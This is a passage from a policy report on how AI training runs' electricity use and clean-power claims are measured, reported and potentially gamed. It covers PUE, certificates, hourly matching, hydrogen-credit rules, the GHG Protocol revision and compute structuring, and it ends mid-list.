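At a PUE of 1.2, a site uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours on overhead for every kilowatt-hour of computing. *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (Patterson, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2021) gives an average PUE of 1.59 for US data centres in 2020 and 1.11 for a Google site in Iowa. It estimates that training one small translation model on eight Nvidia chips would take 316 kilowatt-hours at a data centre with the average PUE and 221 at the Iowa site. With Google's accelerators at the same site, it would take 40. The training needs 1.61 × 10^19 FLOP in all three cases, so energy use is a poor guide to compute unless the inspector also knows which chips and building were used.

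PUE depends on where the operator measures the computing energy. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which sets out what data centres must report, normally has operators measure it at the UPS. Electricity lost between the UPS and the racks (the cabinets that hold the servers) then counts as computing. A July 2026 draft of the next regulation moves the measurement to the racks, according to *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026) by the law firm Linklaters. This should make the reported ratios worse, although Linklaters expects them to improve. If a site draws 10 gigawatt-hours and measures 8.7 at the UPS output, its PUE is just under 1.15, which earns the draft's top grade. If 2 per cent of the 8.7 is lost on the way to the racks, the PUE measured there is 1.17 and the site drops a grade.

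A data center can also have a low PUE while wasting electricity. Leaving idle servers switched on uses more electricity, but it may improve PUE because the idle servers' electricity counts as computing, which spreads the overhead over a larger total.

| Where the reading comes from | What it covers | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Utility meter | Everything the site buys from the grid | Billing-grade |
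| Meter at the UPS | All computing equipment, and losses on the way to the racks | Operator's own meter |
| Sensors in racks and server power supplies | Chips, other processors, memory and fans | Operator's own sensors |
| Sensors on the accelerator | The accelerator alone | Reading supplied by software |
| Job records | One job's share of the readings above | Software estimate |

A data center landlord that charges tenants by the kilowatt-hour also has billing-grade meters inside the building. But nobody normally bills for the electricity a single job uses, and whoever controls the host computer can alter the readings from its chips.

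### From chip-hours to megawatt-hours

Without a separate meter for the run, a developer can estimate its electricity from the number of chips and the running time:

E = N × L × P × S × R × PUE

Here N is the number of chips, L is the running time in hours and P is the average power of one chip. S allows for the rest of the server, and R for spare machines that the developer keeps switched on to replace any that fail.

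The hypothetical developer described earlier ran 10,000 H100s for 67 days, or 16.1 million chip-hours. Suppose each chip drew 600 watts on average, the rest of the server added 40 per cent, spare machines added 8 per cent and the PUE was 1.2.

| What the figure includes | Factor | Total (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerators only | | 9,650 |
| Plus other processors, memory, fans and networking | × 1.4 | 13,500 |
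| Plus spare machines | × 1.08 | 14,600 |
| Plus cooling and power losses | × 1.2 | 17,500 |

A developer that reported only the electricity its accelerators used would leave out 45 per cent of the total. If it left out only the rest of the server, the total would fall from 17,500 to 12,500 megawatt-hours. If a scheme rewarded energy savings without specifying what to count, the developer could report the widest figure for one model and the narrowest for the next, and appear to have cut its use by almost half. The choice of what to count also affects claims to clean power, because the developer would need 17,500 one-megawatt-hour certificates to cover the widest figure and only 9,650 to cover the narrowest.

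If the chip-hours come from an invoice for the whole cluster, they already include the spare machines, so multiplying by R would count those machines twice.

Manufacturers publish each chip's rated power, but it is an unreliable substitute for measurement. At the H100's rated 700 watts, the example would come to 20,400 megawatt-hours. Patterson and colleagues found that rated power can be too low or too high. The chips that trained OpenAI's GPT-3 were rated at 300 watts, but each drew 330 including its share of the server. Google's accelerators were rated at 450 watts but drew between 245 and 310, server included, while training four large models. Rated power would have understated GPT-3's electricity use by 9 per cent and overstated that of Google's models by 45 to 84 per cent.

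### Dividing a site among its jobs

*Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google allocates electricity on machines that serve many products. Software lists the jobs that belong to a model and the machines assigned to them. For each machine, it multiplies the average power in each hour, measured by sensors on the power supplies, by the time the machine was assigned to the job and by the site's PUE. The method identifies idle time separately.

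The company used this method to measure the electricity used for answering users, but the same steps would work for training. The operator would still have to decide which job the idle machines' electricity should count toward. Suppose that during the 67 days the servers in the example used 13,500 megawatt-hours for the training run, 9,000 for answering users, and 1,800 while idle. With a PUE of 1.2, the site's total is 29,160 megawatt-hours.

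| Who bears the idle machines | Training run's share (megawatt-hours) |
|---|---|
| Users' requests only | 16,200 |
| Both, in proportion to the energy they used | 17,500 |
| Training only | 18,360 |

All three rules are defensible. An operator could exploit this by using the first to report on training and the third to report on users' requests, which would leave 2,160 megawatt-hours out of both accounts. An auditor can catch this by requiring one set of accounts for all the jobs at the site and comparing the total with the utility meter.

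That comparison doesn't test the split, because the sum still matches the meter if the operator relabels 2,000 megawatt-hours of training as inference. Hourly or more frequent utility readings would help somewhat. This run drew about 10 megawatts, including overhead, so the site's load should rise and fall by about that much when the run starts and stops. The drop would not appear if the operator filled the freed machines with other work on the same day. Training at a site that does nothing else avoids most of these problems, because the utility's reading then nearly equals the run's electricity use.

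### How far published figures have strayed

Emma Strubell and colleagues estimated in 2019 that Google's search for the Evolved Transformer, a better model design, emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, had the company's records and put the figure at 3.2 tonnes, from 7.5 megawatt-hours of electricity, which means the earlier estimate was 88 times too high.

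Most of the gap came from a misunderstanding. Google's researchers had compared designs on a small stand-in task and trained only the best ones at full size, but Strubell's team assumed full-size training throughout. That assumption alone made the energy estimate 18.7 times too high, even for an organisation with average equipment. The remaining factor of almost five mostly reflects Google's more efficient chips and data centres. Google had an interest in a low number, but the correction is based on measured power and the actual search procedure, and Strubell gave suggestions for the paper that presented it.

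Online calculators were more accurate, but not accurate enough to base a payment on. Patterson and colleagues compared two of them with their own emissions figures, and the calculators' estimates ranged from about half to 2.4 times those figures.

"Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training" gives a figure of 1,287 megawatt-hours for GPT-3, which was calculated from the compute rather than read from an electricity meter. OpenAI had published the total compute, 3.14 × 10^23 FLOP, and told the researchers its chips' speed and power draw and the building's PUE. They divided the compute by the speed to get the running time, 14.8 days on 10,000 chips, and multiplied by the power and the PUE. The calculation is reasonable, but an inspector could not use its result to check OpenAI's compute figure, because working back from the energy would return the same published number.

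The electricity and compute figures that AI21 Labs disclosed in 2024 work out to 3.4 to 4.6 picojoules per FLOP, compared with 14.8 for GPT-3. Newer chips could explain the difference. A comparison like this might reveal a tenfold error in an energy figure, but not a 30 per cent error.

Recent disclosures by large developers have focused on the electricity used to run models rather than to train them. Elsworth and colleagues report that the median text prompt to Google's Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours in May 2025, or 0.10 watt-hours when measured by a narrower method.

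| Part of the figure | Watt-hours per prompt |
|---|---|
| Accelerators | 0.14 |
| Other processors and memory | 0.06 |
| Idle machines | 0.02 |
| Cooling and other overhead | 0.02 |
| Total | 0.24 |

The wider boundary raises the figure from 0.14 to 0.24, which explains only part of the 2.4-fold difference. The rest arises because the narrow method also counts only prompts handled in the most efficient tenth of Google's data centres, which lowers the accelerators' figure from 0.14 to 0.10. A company that wants a low figure can therefore choose favourable sites as well as a narrow boundary.

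Elsworth and colleagues left training to future work. They reported the median energy per prompt because a small number of prompts use far more energy than the rest, so multiplying the median by the number of prompts would understate the total. In June 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said an average ChatGPT prompt used 0.34 watt-hours, but he did not explain what the number included. Two benchmarks that measured energy directly differed sixfold on the energy per prompt of the same Llama model.

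The French developer Mistral had its 2025 life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2 peer-reviewed. According to Elsworth and colleagues, it found that a typical 400-token response caused emissions of 1.14 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 45 millilitres of water. To convert these figures into kilowatt-hours, we would need to know how clean the electricity was and how much of the emissions came from making the equipment.

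### What companies must report

The technical documentation required by the EU AI Act must include a model's energy consumption, but if the developer doesn't know it, Annex XI allows an estimate based on the computing resources used. The annex doesn't say whether to include cooling or spare machines, so the developer in the example could defend either 9,650 or 17,500 megawatt-hours. Like the GPT-3 figure, an estimate made from compute can't serve as independent evidence of that compute. An official should therefore find out whether the figure was metered before using it in a concordance check.

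The EU's 2024 regulation separately requires operators of data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their total energy use, and the computing equipment's share of it, to a European database every year. They must also keep a record of their measurement points and devices for ten years. The European Commission and the site's national government can see the figures for each site, but the public sees only national and EU totals and averages. Each report covers a whole data centre for a calendar year, so a 67-day training run doesn't appear separately.

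The European Commission's *Assessment of the energy performance and sustainability of data centres in EU* (2025) found that 770 of an estimated 2,199 data centres, or 35 per cent, reported in the first round.

| Country | Estimated data centres | Reporting |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 50% |
| Ireland | 123 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7% |
| Czechia | 50 | 0% |

These percentages are not true compliance rates, because at least 101 of the 770 sites were below the 500-kilowatt threshold and nobody knows how many of the 2,199 are above it. Only 55 sites reported more than 10 megawatts of installed capacity, the size that matters most for large training runs. The Green Web Foundation knew of no consequences for operators that failed to report, according to its *What we’ve learned about the sustainability of data centres in Europe*.

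Part of the problem is that the operator may be unable to supply the data. Over half of the reporting sites were colocation centres, where customers install and run their own servers in a rented building. The operator may lack access to its customers' readings, or its contracts may forbid sharing them.

The researchers judged 76.8 per cent of the participating sites reliable. They checked whether the numbers were plausible, for example whether a site's PUE fell within the expected range, but did not audit the meters. These checks catch typing errors and wrong units. An operator that reported half its true total energy and half its true computing energy would have the same PUE and could easily pass.

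In September 2026 the Commission published a successor regulation, which the European Parliament and EU governments then had two months to oppose. It adds a public label for each site, with the first due by 15 August 2027, according to Mondaq's *Data Centres*. The label will grade energy efficiency by PUE, a measure of the building's energy overhead, but won't show the site's total electricity use, according to InfoCom, a Greek trade news site. The July draft left auditing even part of the reported data as a possible topic for a review due by the end of 2028, according to Linklaters.

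A US tax on data centres' electricity use, like the one Virginia's lawmakers approved, needs little more than the utility's meter readings. The amount billed is weaker evidence of consumption, because it can include charges for unused capacity. Faivre and Cen describe an Ohio tariff under which large data centres must pay for at least 85 per cent of the capacity they contracted, for up to 12 years, even if they use less. A site that reserved 100 megawatts and used 40 would pay for 85, so an auditor who inferred consumption from the bill would get more than double the true figure.

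## Showing where the electricity came from

No meter can show which power station supplied a training run. Electrons on an alternating-current grid move back and forth over a tiny distance many times a second, so none travels from a wind farm to a data centre. Engineers can calculate how much power flows along each line, but not which power station it came from. A claim about the electricity's origin therefore depends on bookkeeping about who has the right to count each station's output.

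### Records of origin

| Record | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Energy attribute certificate | A plant generated one megawatt-hour from a given source | Whether it would have done so anyway, and usually in which hour |
| Power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract for a plant's output | The buyer has committed money to a named plant | Whether the plant ran when the buyer used power |
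| On-site plant with its own meter | How much the site generated for itself | Which of the site's jobs used it |
| Grid average | The mix of sources on the local grid | Anything the buyer did to change the mix |

Most claims about where electricity came from rely on certificates, even when the buyer has signed a PPA, because the contract normally passes the plant's certificates to the buyer. The owner of a wind farm first enrols it with a registry, which tracks the certificates, and files its type, location and start date. The registry then issues one certificate, with its own serial number, for each megawatt-hour the wind farm's meter records. The owner can sell the certificate with the electricity or separately, so a data centre in Ohio can buy ordinary power from its local utility and certificates from Texas. To claim the clean power, the buyer has the registry cancel the certificate (Americans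 say "retire"), after which nobody can sell or use it again.

Cancellation stops two companies from claiming the same certificate, but the same clean power can still count twice through the grid average. Suppose a grid generates 1,000 gigawatt-hours a year, 300 of them clean, and some companies hold certificates for 100 of the clean ones. If everyone else reports the grid average of 30 per cent clean, they count part of those 100 gigawatt-hours again. To avoid this, they can use the residual mix, which GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Feedback Summary* (2026) defines as the emission rate of energy that nobody has claimed. In this example, 200 of the 900 unclaimed gigawatt-hours are clean, or 22 per cent. Many places publish no residual mix, and companies there can still use the average.

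A subsidy adds another risk of double counting. If a registry's record shows that a company cancelled 17,500 certificates but omits the training run they were for, the company could show the same record to two subsidy offices. Each office can prevent this by requiring the company to name the run and the subsidy when it cancels the certificates.

### Llama 3.1: thousands of tonnes, or none

The Greenhouse Gas (GHG) Protocol, whose standards thousands of companies use to report their emissions, puts purchased electricity in a category called Scope 2. Since 2015 it has required companies to report this category in two ways. The location-based method multiplies the electricity a company uses by the average emission rate of the local grid. The market-based method uses the emission rate of whatever the company bought, so a megawatt-hour with a wind certificate counts as zero emissions.

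Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, the model card for the whole Llama 3.1 family, gives both results for training.

| Model | Location-based emissions (tonnes of CO2 equivalent) | Market-based emissions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 420 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 2,040 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 8,930 | 0 |
| Total | 11,390 | 0 |

Meta bases the zeros on its claim that it has matched all its electricity use with renewable energy since 2020. By that reasoning, every model it has trained since then has market-based emissions of zero, however much electricity the training used. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks changes in companies' documents, quotes the model card for the later Llama 4, which gives location-based emissions of 1,999 tonnes, more than 80 per cent below the earlier generation's, and market-based emissions of zero again. A government that paid for low market-based emissions would have paid Meta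 the same rate for both generations.

The location-based figure also has problems. The card lists 700 watts per chip, which is the H100's rated power, and dividing the emissions by the resulting electricity gives about 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour for all three models. The card describes the power figure as adjusted for the building's overhead, but 700 watts allows nothing for cooling or the rest of the server. With the allowances used in the previous section's example, the total would be about 50% higher. Outsiders can't easily resolve this. A user of the model-sharing site Hugging Face, mrchrisadams (2024), pointed out in *What is the methodology used to measure the carbon footprint* that the card's link to its method led to a paper that seemed to be about Google.

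The location-based method also does not reward a developer for buying clean power. A developer that pays for a new wind farm next to its data centre reports almost the same emissions as a neighbour that does nothing, because the wind farm barely changes the grid average. If the developer instead moves its run to a region with old hydroelectric dams, it reports a large cut, although the dams were already running and other users in that region may now have to rely more on gas. The market-based method does respond to purchases, but a purchase is worth paying for only if it changes what happens on the grid.

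### Additionality, hourly matching and deliverability

Additionality, called incrementality in American rules, requires the clean supply to be new. If a developer buys certificates from a forty-year-old dam, the dam generates no more than before. An authority can't observe whether a plant would have existed without the buyer, so in practice it checks the plant's age.

Deliverability requires the plant to be on a grid that can carry its electricity to the user. Texas has its own grid with few links to its neighbours, so extra solar power there can do little to displace a gas plant in Ohio.

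Hourly matching requires the plant to have generated the power in the hour the buyer used it. This makes a large difference for AI training, which draws nearly constant power day and night. A run that draws 100 megawatts for 24 hours uses 2,400 megawatt-hours. A solar farm that generates 2,400 megawatt-hours that day matches the run's total use, but not its use at night.

| Time of day | Run uses (MWh) | Solar farm generates (MWh) | Matched in the same hour (MWh) |
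|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 to 06:00 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 06:00 to 08:00 and 16:00 to 18:00 (80 MW) | 400 | 320 | 320 |
| 08:00 to 10:00 and 14:00 to 16:00 (200 MW) | 400 | 800 | 400 |
| 10:00 to 14:00 (320 MW) | 400 | 1,280 | 400 |
| Total | 2,400 | 2,400 | 1,120 |

Under annual matching, the developer cancels 2,400 certificates and reports that the run used 100 per cent solar power. Under hourly matching, the solar share is 47 per cent. At Meta's implied rate of 0.41 tonnes per megawatt-hour, the other 1,280 megawatt-hours account for about 525 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with zero under annual matching. Annual matching also allows certificates from July to cover a run in December.

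A second solar farm of the same size would raise the hourly share only to 50 per cent, because neither farm generates anything at night. To raise it much further, the developer would need wind, nuclear or geothermal power, or a battery that could move about 1,280 megawatt-hours from midday to the rest of the day.

The score also depends on whether the rule counts clean power already on the grid. Volts, a clean-energy newsletter, reports that in a Princeton University group's modelling of California, every company starts with a score of 64 per cent because the grid is fairly clean. A company that buys the cheapest clean power to cover its whole annual use reaches 75 per cent, so a subsidy based on the total score would mostly reward the company's location.

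Until recently almost no registry could support an hourly test, because certificates carried only the month or year of generation. Google's *A smarter way to track and buy clean energy*, published in November 2026, describes certificates that record the hour of generation. A market for them opened in October 2025 in PJM, the grid region that serves the US Mid-Atlantic, and trading volume grew by 437 per cent in a year. Prices were higher for evening hours, when solar output falls. A fund that Google supports has paid five of the largest registry operators to adapt their systems, but only one is ready. The others expect to finish in early 2027.

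### Hydrogen subsidies that already use the tests

Factories can make hydrogen by splitting water with electric current, so governments have had to decide what electricity counts as clean. The US tax credit for clean hydrogen, Section 45V, depends on the emissions per kilogram of hydrogen. The amounts below, from the IRS's *Credit for Production of Clean Hydrogen and Energy Credit* (2025), are before inflation adjustments and apply to factories that meet wage and apprenticeship conditions.

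| Emissions (kg of CO2 equivalent per kg of hydrogen) | Credit per kg |
|---|---|
| Below 0.45 | $3.00 |
| 0.45 to below 1.5 | $1.00 |
| 1.5 to below 2.5 | $0.75 |
| 2.5 to 4 | $0.60 |
| Above 4 | Nothing |

The hydrogen credit rises in steps as emissions fall, and the payment triples at the threshold of 0.45 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilogram of hydrogen. Making a kilogram of hydrogen takes roughly 50 kilowatt-hours, so ordinary grid power, at 0.41 kilograms of carbon dioxide per kilowatt-hour, causes about 20 kilograms of emissions. A factory on grid power gets nothing unless it can show that its electricity was clean. If it can, the credit is worth about $60 per megawatt-hour of electricity used.

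Suppose the solar farm in the example supplied a hydrogen factory instead of a training run. Under annual matching, the factory could run all day, make 48,000 kilograms and collect $144,000. Under hourly matching, more than half its electricity would count as grid power, and running all day would earn it nothing. It could instead run only on the matched 1,120 megawatt-hours, make 22,400 kilograms and collect about $67,000.

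The final 45V rules, published in January 2025, apply all three tests. The factory's power must come from a plant that began operating no more than 36 months before the factory did, according to PV Tech's *Navigating the new reality*. It must also come from the same region, though the rules allow some transfers between regions, and a qualified registry must record the certificates and their retirement, according to RSM's *Final regulations issued for the clean hydrogen production credit*. Factories may match by the year until 2030 and must match by the hour after that, even if they opened earlier.

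The exceptions weaken the additionality test. According to Orrick's *Section 45V Clean Hydrogen Tax Credits* (2025), older plants count if they have recently added carbon capture, are nuclear plants that might otherwise close, or are in a state whose climate laws should stop emissions from rising. Only California and Washington qualified at the time. The nuclear exception covers up to 200 megawatt-hours per reactor for each hour of operation, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Clean Hydrogen Regulations Finalized*. Each exception has a rationale but requires the government to judge what would have happened without the subsidy, which the age test was meant to avoid.

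In July 2025, Congress moved the deadline for factories to begin construction from the start of 2033 to the start of 2028 (EY, 2025). A factory that opens in 2028 and collects the credit for the full ten years can use annual matching for only two of those years.

The EU's rules for renewable hydrogen are similar. A producer normally needs a PPA with a new plant in a connected area. Guarantees of origin alone are enough only where renewables supply more than 90 per cent of the local market's power, according to Mondaq's *The European Union And Austria’s Hydrogen Push*. Producers may match their electricity use to renewable generation by the month at first, but must match it by the hour from 2030. In 2026 the European Commission approved a €1.3 billion German scheme that pays per kilogram for up to ten years, but only for hydrogen that meets these criteria, according to The Brussels Times'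 *EU okays Germany's €1.3b hydrogen push promising deep CO2 cuts*. The Commission has promised to review the criteria because the industry has grown more slowly than it expected, and could propose easier ones before the end of 2026.

Tax breaks for data centres have had much looser conditions. Illinois's 2019 sales-tax exemption, for example, required an operator to show that its site was carbon-neutral or had a green-building certificate, so an efficient building that ran entirely on coal power could qualify.

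Shutting down at sunset costs AI developers more than it costs hydrogen producers, because stopping a training run leaves very expensive chips idle. Developers would probably buy clean power at night instead. Utility Dive reports that, according to the Princeton group, hourly matching could add more than $20 per megawatt-hour. The earlier example, a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, used 17,500 megawatt-hours. At $20 each, the extra cost would be $350,000, or 2.5 per cent of the roughly $14 million that the chips would cost at Heim and Koessler's optimistic rental price. A strict test would therefore not price developers out of training, at least at that premium.

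### What certificates do to emissions

The best-known evidence against annual certificates is a 2022 study by Anders Bjørn and colleagues in *Nature Climate Change*. It covered 115 companies with climate targets approved by the Science Based Targets initiative (SBTi), which checks corporate targets against the Paris Agreement. The data came from the companies' disclosures to the non-profit CDP, according to the University of Edinburgh's *Firms inflate green energy claims, study finds*.

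Most of the fall in these companies' reported Scope 2 emissions between 2015 and 2019 came from certificates, according to Scientific American's *Renewable Energy Credits Allow Companies to Overstate Emissions Reductions*. Bjørn and colleagues put the real reduction at about 10 per cent, which Scimex's *Renewable energy certificates might be inflating emissions drops* describes as barely in line with the Paris goal of keeping warming well below 2°C. Bloomberg's *Companies’ Climate Goals in Jeopardy from Flawed Energy Credits* reports that if companies kept using certificates this way, 42 per cent of their promised Scope 2 cuts would not be real.

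The study excludes the emissions cuts that companies claimed through certificates, without measuring what each certificate did. If some purchases helped to finance new plants, the true reduction was larger than 10 per cent. But the companies in the sample had volunteered for outside scrutiny of their targets, so other companies probably didn't buy better certificates.

New supply doesn't solve the problem by itself. *System-level Impacts of Voluntary Carbon-free Electricity Procurement Strategies*, by Xu, Ricks and colleagues, compares ways of buying clean electricity using a model of the power system. In the model, matching a customer's annual use with new, local clean power had zero or nearly zero long-run effect on emissions under US policy at the time. Solar and wind farms are already cheap enough for others to build, so a farm that an AI developer contracts for largely replaces one that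 somebody else would have built. The developer's demand at night still keeps gas plants running. Hourly matching with new, local supply cut emissions significantly, because the buyer had to pay for clean power even in hours when it was scarce.

Other models show effects in broadly the same direction. EPRI, a research institute that works with electric companies, found in *System Effects of 24/7 Carbon-Free Electricity Procurement* that annual matching had a more limited effect than hourly matching. Riepin and Brown (2024) found in *On the means, costs, and system-level impacts of 24/7 carbon-free energy procurement* that hourly matching still cut emissions significantly as grids became cleaner.

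These results all come from models and depend on policy. If a binding law already requires enough renewable power for everyone else, and the developer's solar farm can't count toward that requirement, the farm is more likely to be a real addition. Modelling of hydrogen production suggests that annual matching can then cut emissions about as much as hourly matching, at lower cost. Some of the researchers had ties to companies that favour hourly matching. Eavor, a geothermal company that could sell power at night, reports that Google gave grant support to an earlier report by the Princeton group, and that co-author Jesse Jenkins chaired Eavor's advisory board. These ties are a reason to look for independent replication, which EPRI's work partly provides.

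### The case against hourly rules

Some critics would measure avoided emissions instead of matching megawatt-hours. Their method, consequential accounting, estimates which power plants raise their output when a buyer uses more electricity and which lower it when the buyer's clean plant generates. Suppose the 17,500 megawatt-hours in the example come from gas plants that raise their output and emit 0.4 tonnes per megawatt-hour, for a total of 7,000 tonnes. A solar farm that displaces coal power emitting 0.9 tonnes per megawatt-hour could cancel those emissions by generating about 7,800 megawatt-hours. The developer would pay for less than half as much solar power and would have a reason to build it where the grid is dirtiest.

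Short-run emission rates can correctly estimate how a clean-power purchase affects emissions over the next hour, but over ten years the effect depends on what other companies build. Xu and colleagues tested a strategy based on these rates and found it about as ineffective as annual matching, because the developer's solar farm displaced other solar farms. The disagreement is about whether a purchase changes which plants get built. Meter readings can't settle this, because nobody can observe the same grid without the purchase.

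Hourly scores can also hide differences in which hours a company covers. RECS, a trade body for the certificate market, points out that two companies could both report 50 per cent hourly matching even if one bought power for hours when it was scarce and the other only for sunny hours. A subsidy could pay more for the scarce hours, but the office would then have to set a price for each hour.

Companies mostly object to the cost and complexity of the stricter rules. Mike Nolan of Schneider Electric, which advises companies on buying energy, argued in an interview for pv magazine's *Keeping the GHG Protocol an engine of corporate PPA growth* (2026) that most markets can't yet track hourly data and that mandatory rules could discourage the contracts that finance new plants. He also said most corporate buyers have no large energy team or specialised software. In *Navigating the Future of Scope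 2*, the cloud company Akamai says it prefers monthly, quarterly or yearly matching while grids change. Google, a large buyer of renewable power, supports the stricter rules.

These are serious objections to a standard that thousands of companies must use, but they are much weaker against a condition for a training subsidy. The applicants would be few and large, their sites already have meters, and applying is voluntary. If the extra cost deters them, the government can raise the subsidy, which it can't do with a reporting standard because there is no payment to raise.

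### A revision due in 2028

The GHG Protocol has been trying since 2022 to tighten its 2015 guidance, under which companies only have to match certificates to their consumption "as close as possible" in time. In October 2025 it proposed hourly matching for large organisations and a test of whether the electricity could be delivered to the user. The proposal included an exemption for smaller users and possible protection for existing long-term contracts, but no explicit test of whether purchases added new supply.

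Almost 1,100 organisations and individuals responded. GHG Protocol's *Scope 2 Public Consultation Summary* (2026) breaks down the 909 who rated hourly matching.

| Respondents | Number | Support | Little or no support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies | 429 | 12% | 82% |
| Industry groups | 76 | 12% | 82% |
| Energy suppliers and utilities | 81 | 26% | 62% |
| Universities and researchers | 31 | 48% | 45% |
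| Non-profit organisations | 71 | 49% | 45% |
| Data and software providers | 21 | 81% | 19% |
| All, including other groups | 909 | 22% | 70% |

Most companies that would pay for hourly data opposed the rule, while most firms that would sell it approved. Among opponents, 87 per cent feared that the rule would discourage clean-energy buying, and 71 per cent doubted that it would make emission figures meaningfully more accurate. Among supporters, 96 per cent said it would better reflect how grids work and prevent claims such as using solar power at night. Support for deliverability was only slightly higher, at 30 per cent of all respondents and 19 per cent of companies, according to ESG Today's *Vast Majority of Companies Oppose Tougher GHG Protocol Scope 2 Reporting Proposals*. Because respondents chose to take part and nearly half were companies, the percentages measure the opposition the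 proposal would face but are weak evidence of whether the rule would cut emissions.

In July 2026 the board that oversees the standard considered splitting the market-based method into two measures. One would apply strict tests, and the other would allow annual matching with few or no geographic limits. In an informal poll, a supermajority supported developing both, with different requirements and permitted claims, according to GHG Protocol's *Independent Standard Board* (2026). The board has not decided whether companies would have to report both. The GHG Protocol is merging its corporate standards with those of the International Organization for Standardization. Under the timetable announced on 29 July, GHG Protocol (2026) expects another consultation in the second quarter of 2027 and publication in the last quarter of 2028.

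A government that started a subsidy in 2027 and asked for "market-based emissions under the GHG Protocol" would therefore get figures from the 2015 method, which uses annual matching. After 2028 the same phrase might refer to two different numbers, so the government would do better to write the three tests into its own rules.

Other bodies are moving sooner. Wright (2026) reports in *New climate standards could expose gaps in corporate '100% renewable' tariffs* that the SBTi will require major energy users to disclose how closely their electricity use matches renewable generation hour by hour. If the requirement covers AI developers, a subsidy office could compare a developer's claim for one training run with the hourly figures for the whole company.

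### Gaming a clean-power claim

A company can make one training run look clean by reassigning wind certificates between its own sites. Suppose it uses 500,000 megawatt-hours a year and has a contract for 100,000 from a wind farm that opened last year, so its electricity is 20 per cent clean. A government then offers $10 for every clean megawatt-hour used in training. The company assigns 17,500 of its wind certificates to a run that uses 17,500 megawatt-hours. The run now counts as 100 per cent clean, and the company collects $175,000. The rest of its operations fall to 17 per cent clean, and emissions don't change.

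All the documents in this claim are true. The wind farm is new, and it can pass the deliverability test if it is on the right grid. Hourly matching can be easier for a large company, because it can assign the windy night hours from its whole portfolio to the subsidised run and the sunny hours to its office buildings. To catch the manoeuvre, the office has to compare the company's total clean supply before and after the claim and pay only for the increase. That total has to include affiliates, or the company can move certificates in from a subsidiary.

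Buying certificates from old plants is simpler. If certificates from old dams cost $2 each, a developer can cover the 17,500 megawatt-hours for $35,000, collect the same $175,000 and keep $140,000. An age test blocks this with little effort, because the registry has the plant's start date. But exceptions to the test make it possible again. A compute subsidy that copied the 45V exception for Washington, a state with many old hydroelectric dams, would let developers there claim power that the dams have generated for decades.

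Hourly matching can fail if claimants are allowed to estimate their hourly use. The GHG Protocol's proposal would let companies without hourly data apply a standard load profile, a typical pattern of use over the day. This is reasonable for a small office. But if the 100-megawatt run used a profile that put two-thirds of its electricity between 06:00 and 18:00, its hourly share would rise from 47 to 58 per cent without any change in the supply. A subsidy office can avoid the problem by accepting only metered data, which a data centre of that size can provide.

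A claim about purchased electricity can leave out on-site gas turbines. Suppose the run gets 40 of its 100 megawatts from the grid and 60 from turbines beside the building. Over 24 hours, it buys 960 megawatt-hours and generates 1,440. The developer cancels 960 certificates and truthfully reports that all its purchased electricity was renewable. If the turbines emit half a tonne per megawatt-hour, they release 720 tonnes that day. The GHG Protocol counts emissions from fuel a company burns itself in Scope 1, so neither Scope 2 figure includes them.

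If another company owns the on-site gas turbines and sells their output to the developer, the power counts as purchased electricity and its emissions move back into Scope 2. The developer could then try to bring its market-based emissions to zero with certificates from a distant wind farm, but its claim would be no more honest. An office can find the power generated on site by subtracting the utility's reading from the site's total consumption, and it can check the result against the gas supplier's bills, whoever owns the turbines.

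## Splitting, moving and padding training runs

A developer can change the figure an authority sees without falsifying any records, by splitting a training run, moving it or adding work to it. Compute structuring means splitting or altering computing jobs so that a rule does not apply to them. The term comes from banking, where American authorities have long dealt with customers who split up cash deposits.

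### Splitting cash deposits

American banks must report cash deposits or withdrawals that add up to more than $10,000 in a business day. A customer who wants to avoid the report might split $24,000 into three deposits of $8,000. This is illegal even if the customer earned the money honestly. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network explains in *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) that a person commits the offence by arranging cash transactions, in any amount and at any number of banks, in order to evade the report.

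One defence against splitting is to add the parts together, which doesn't require evidence of why they were split. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation*, a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in a day. Three deposits of $8,000 then trigger a report, just as a single deposit of $24,000 would. But the rule covers only one bank and one day, so a customer can avoid aggregation by using several banks or spreading the deposits over several days.

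Beyond that limit the authorities have to infer purpose from a pattern, and they can get it badly wrong. A Treasury audit, TIGTA's *Criminal Investigation Enforced Structuring Laws Primarily Against Legal Source Funds* (2017), found that when Internal Revenue Service agents seized money they suspected people of structuring, they had mostly relied on the pattern of deposits and questioned the owners afterwards, if at all. In 91 per cent of 278 sampled investigations, the money was legal. In 54 cases the owners had a reasonable explanation, and the auditors found no sign that agents had looked into most of these explanations. FinCEN now tells banks that deposits near $10,000 don't by themselves require a suspicious activity report.

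### Splitting a training run

A developer can structure its compute use to evade a limit in roughly three ways. It can run consecutive jobs that each stay below the limit, with each job continuing from the model the last one produced. It can split one job across several accounts, cloud companies or sites at the same time. Or it can disguise a job as another kind of work, such as a climate simulation.

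The EU and California thresholds count the compute behind a model wherever and whenever the developer used it, so they already aggregate split runs, without the one-day limit. A developer that divides a run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP equally among four cloud companies must still meet all the EU's duties, though the run is harder to find because each company sees only 5 × 10^24 FLOP. Splitting does change what a developer owes or receives if a rule applies to each account, contract or claimant.

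### The argument that detection is feasible

Cloud companies could probably detect structuring with records they mostly have already, argue Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, a paper for the AAAI conference on AI. They make five assumptions:

- Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
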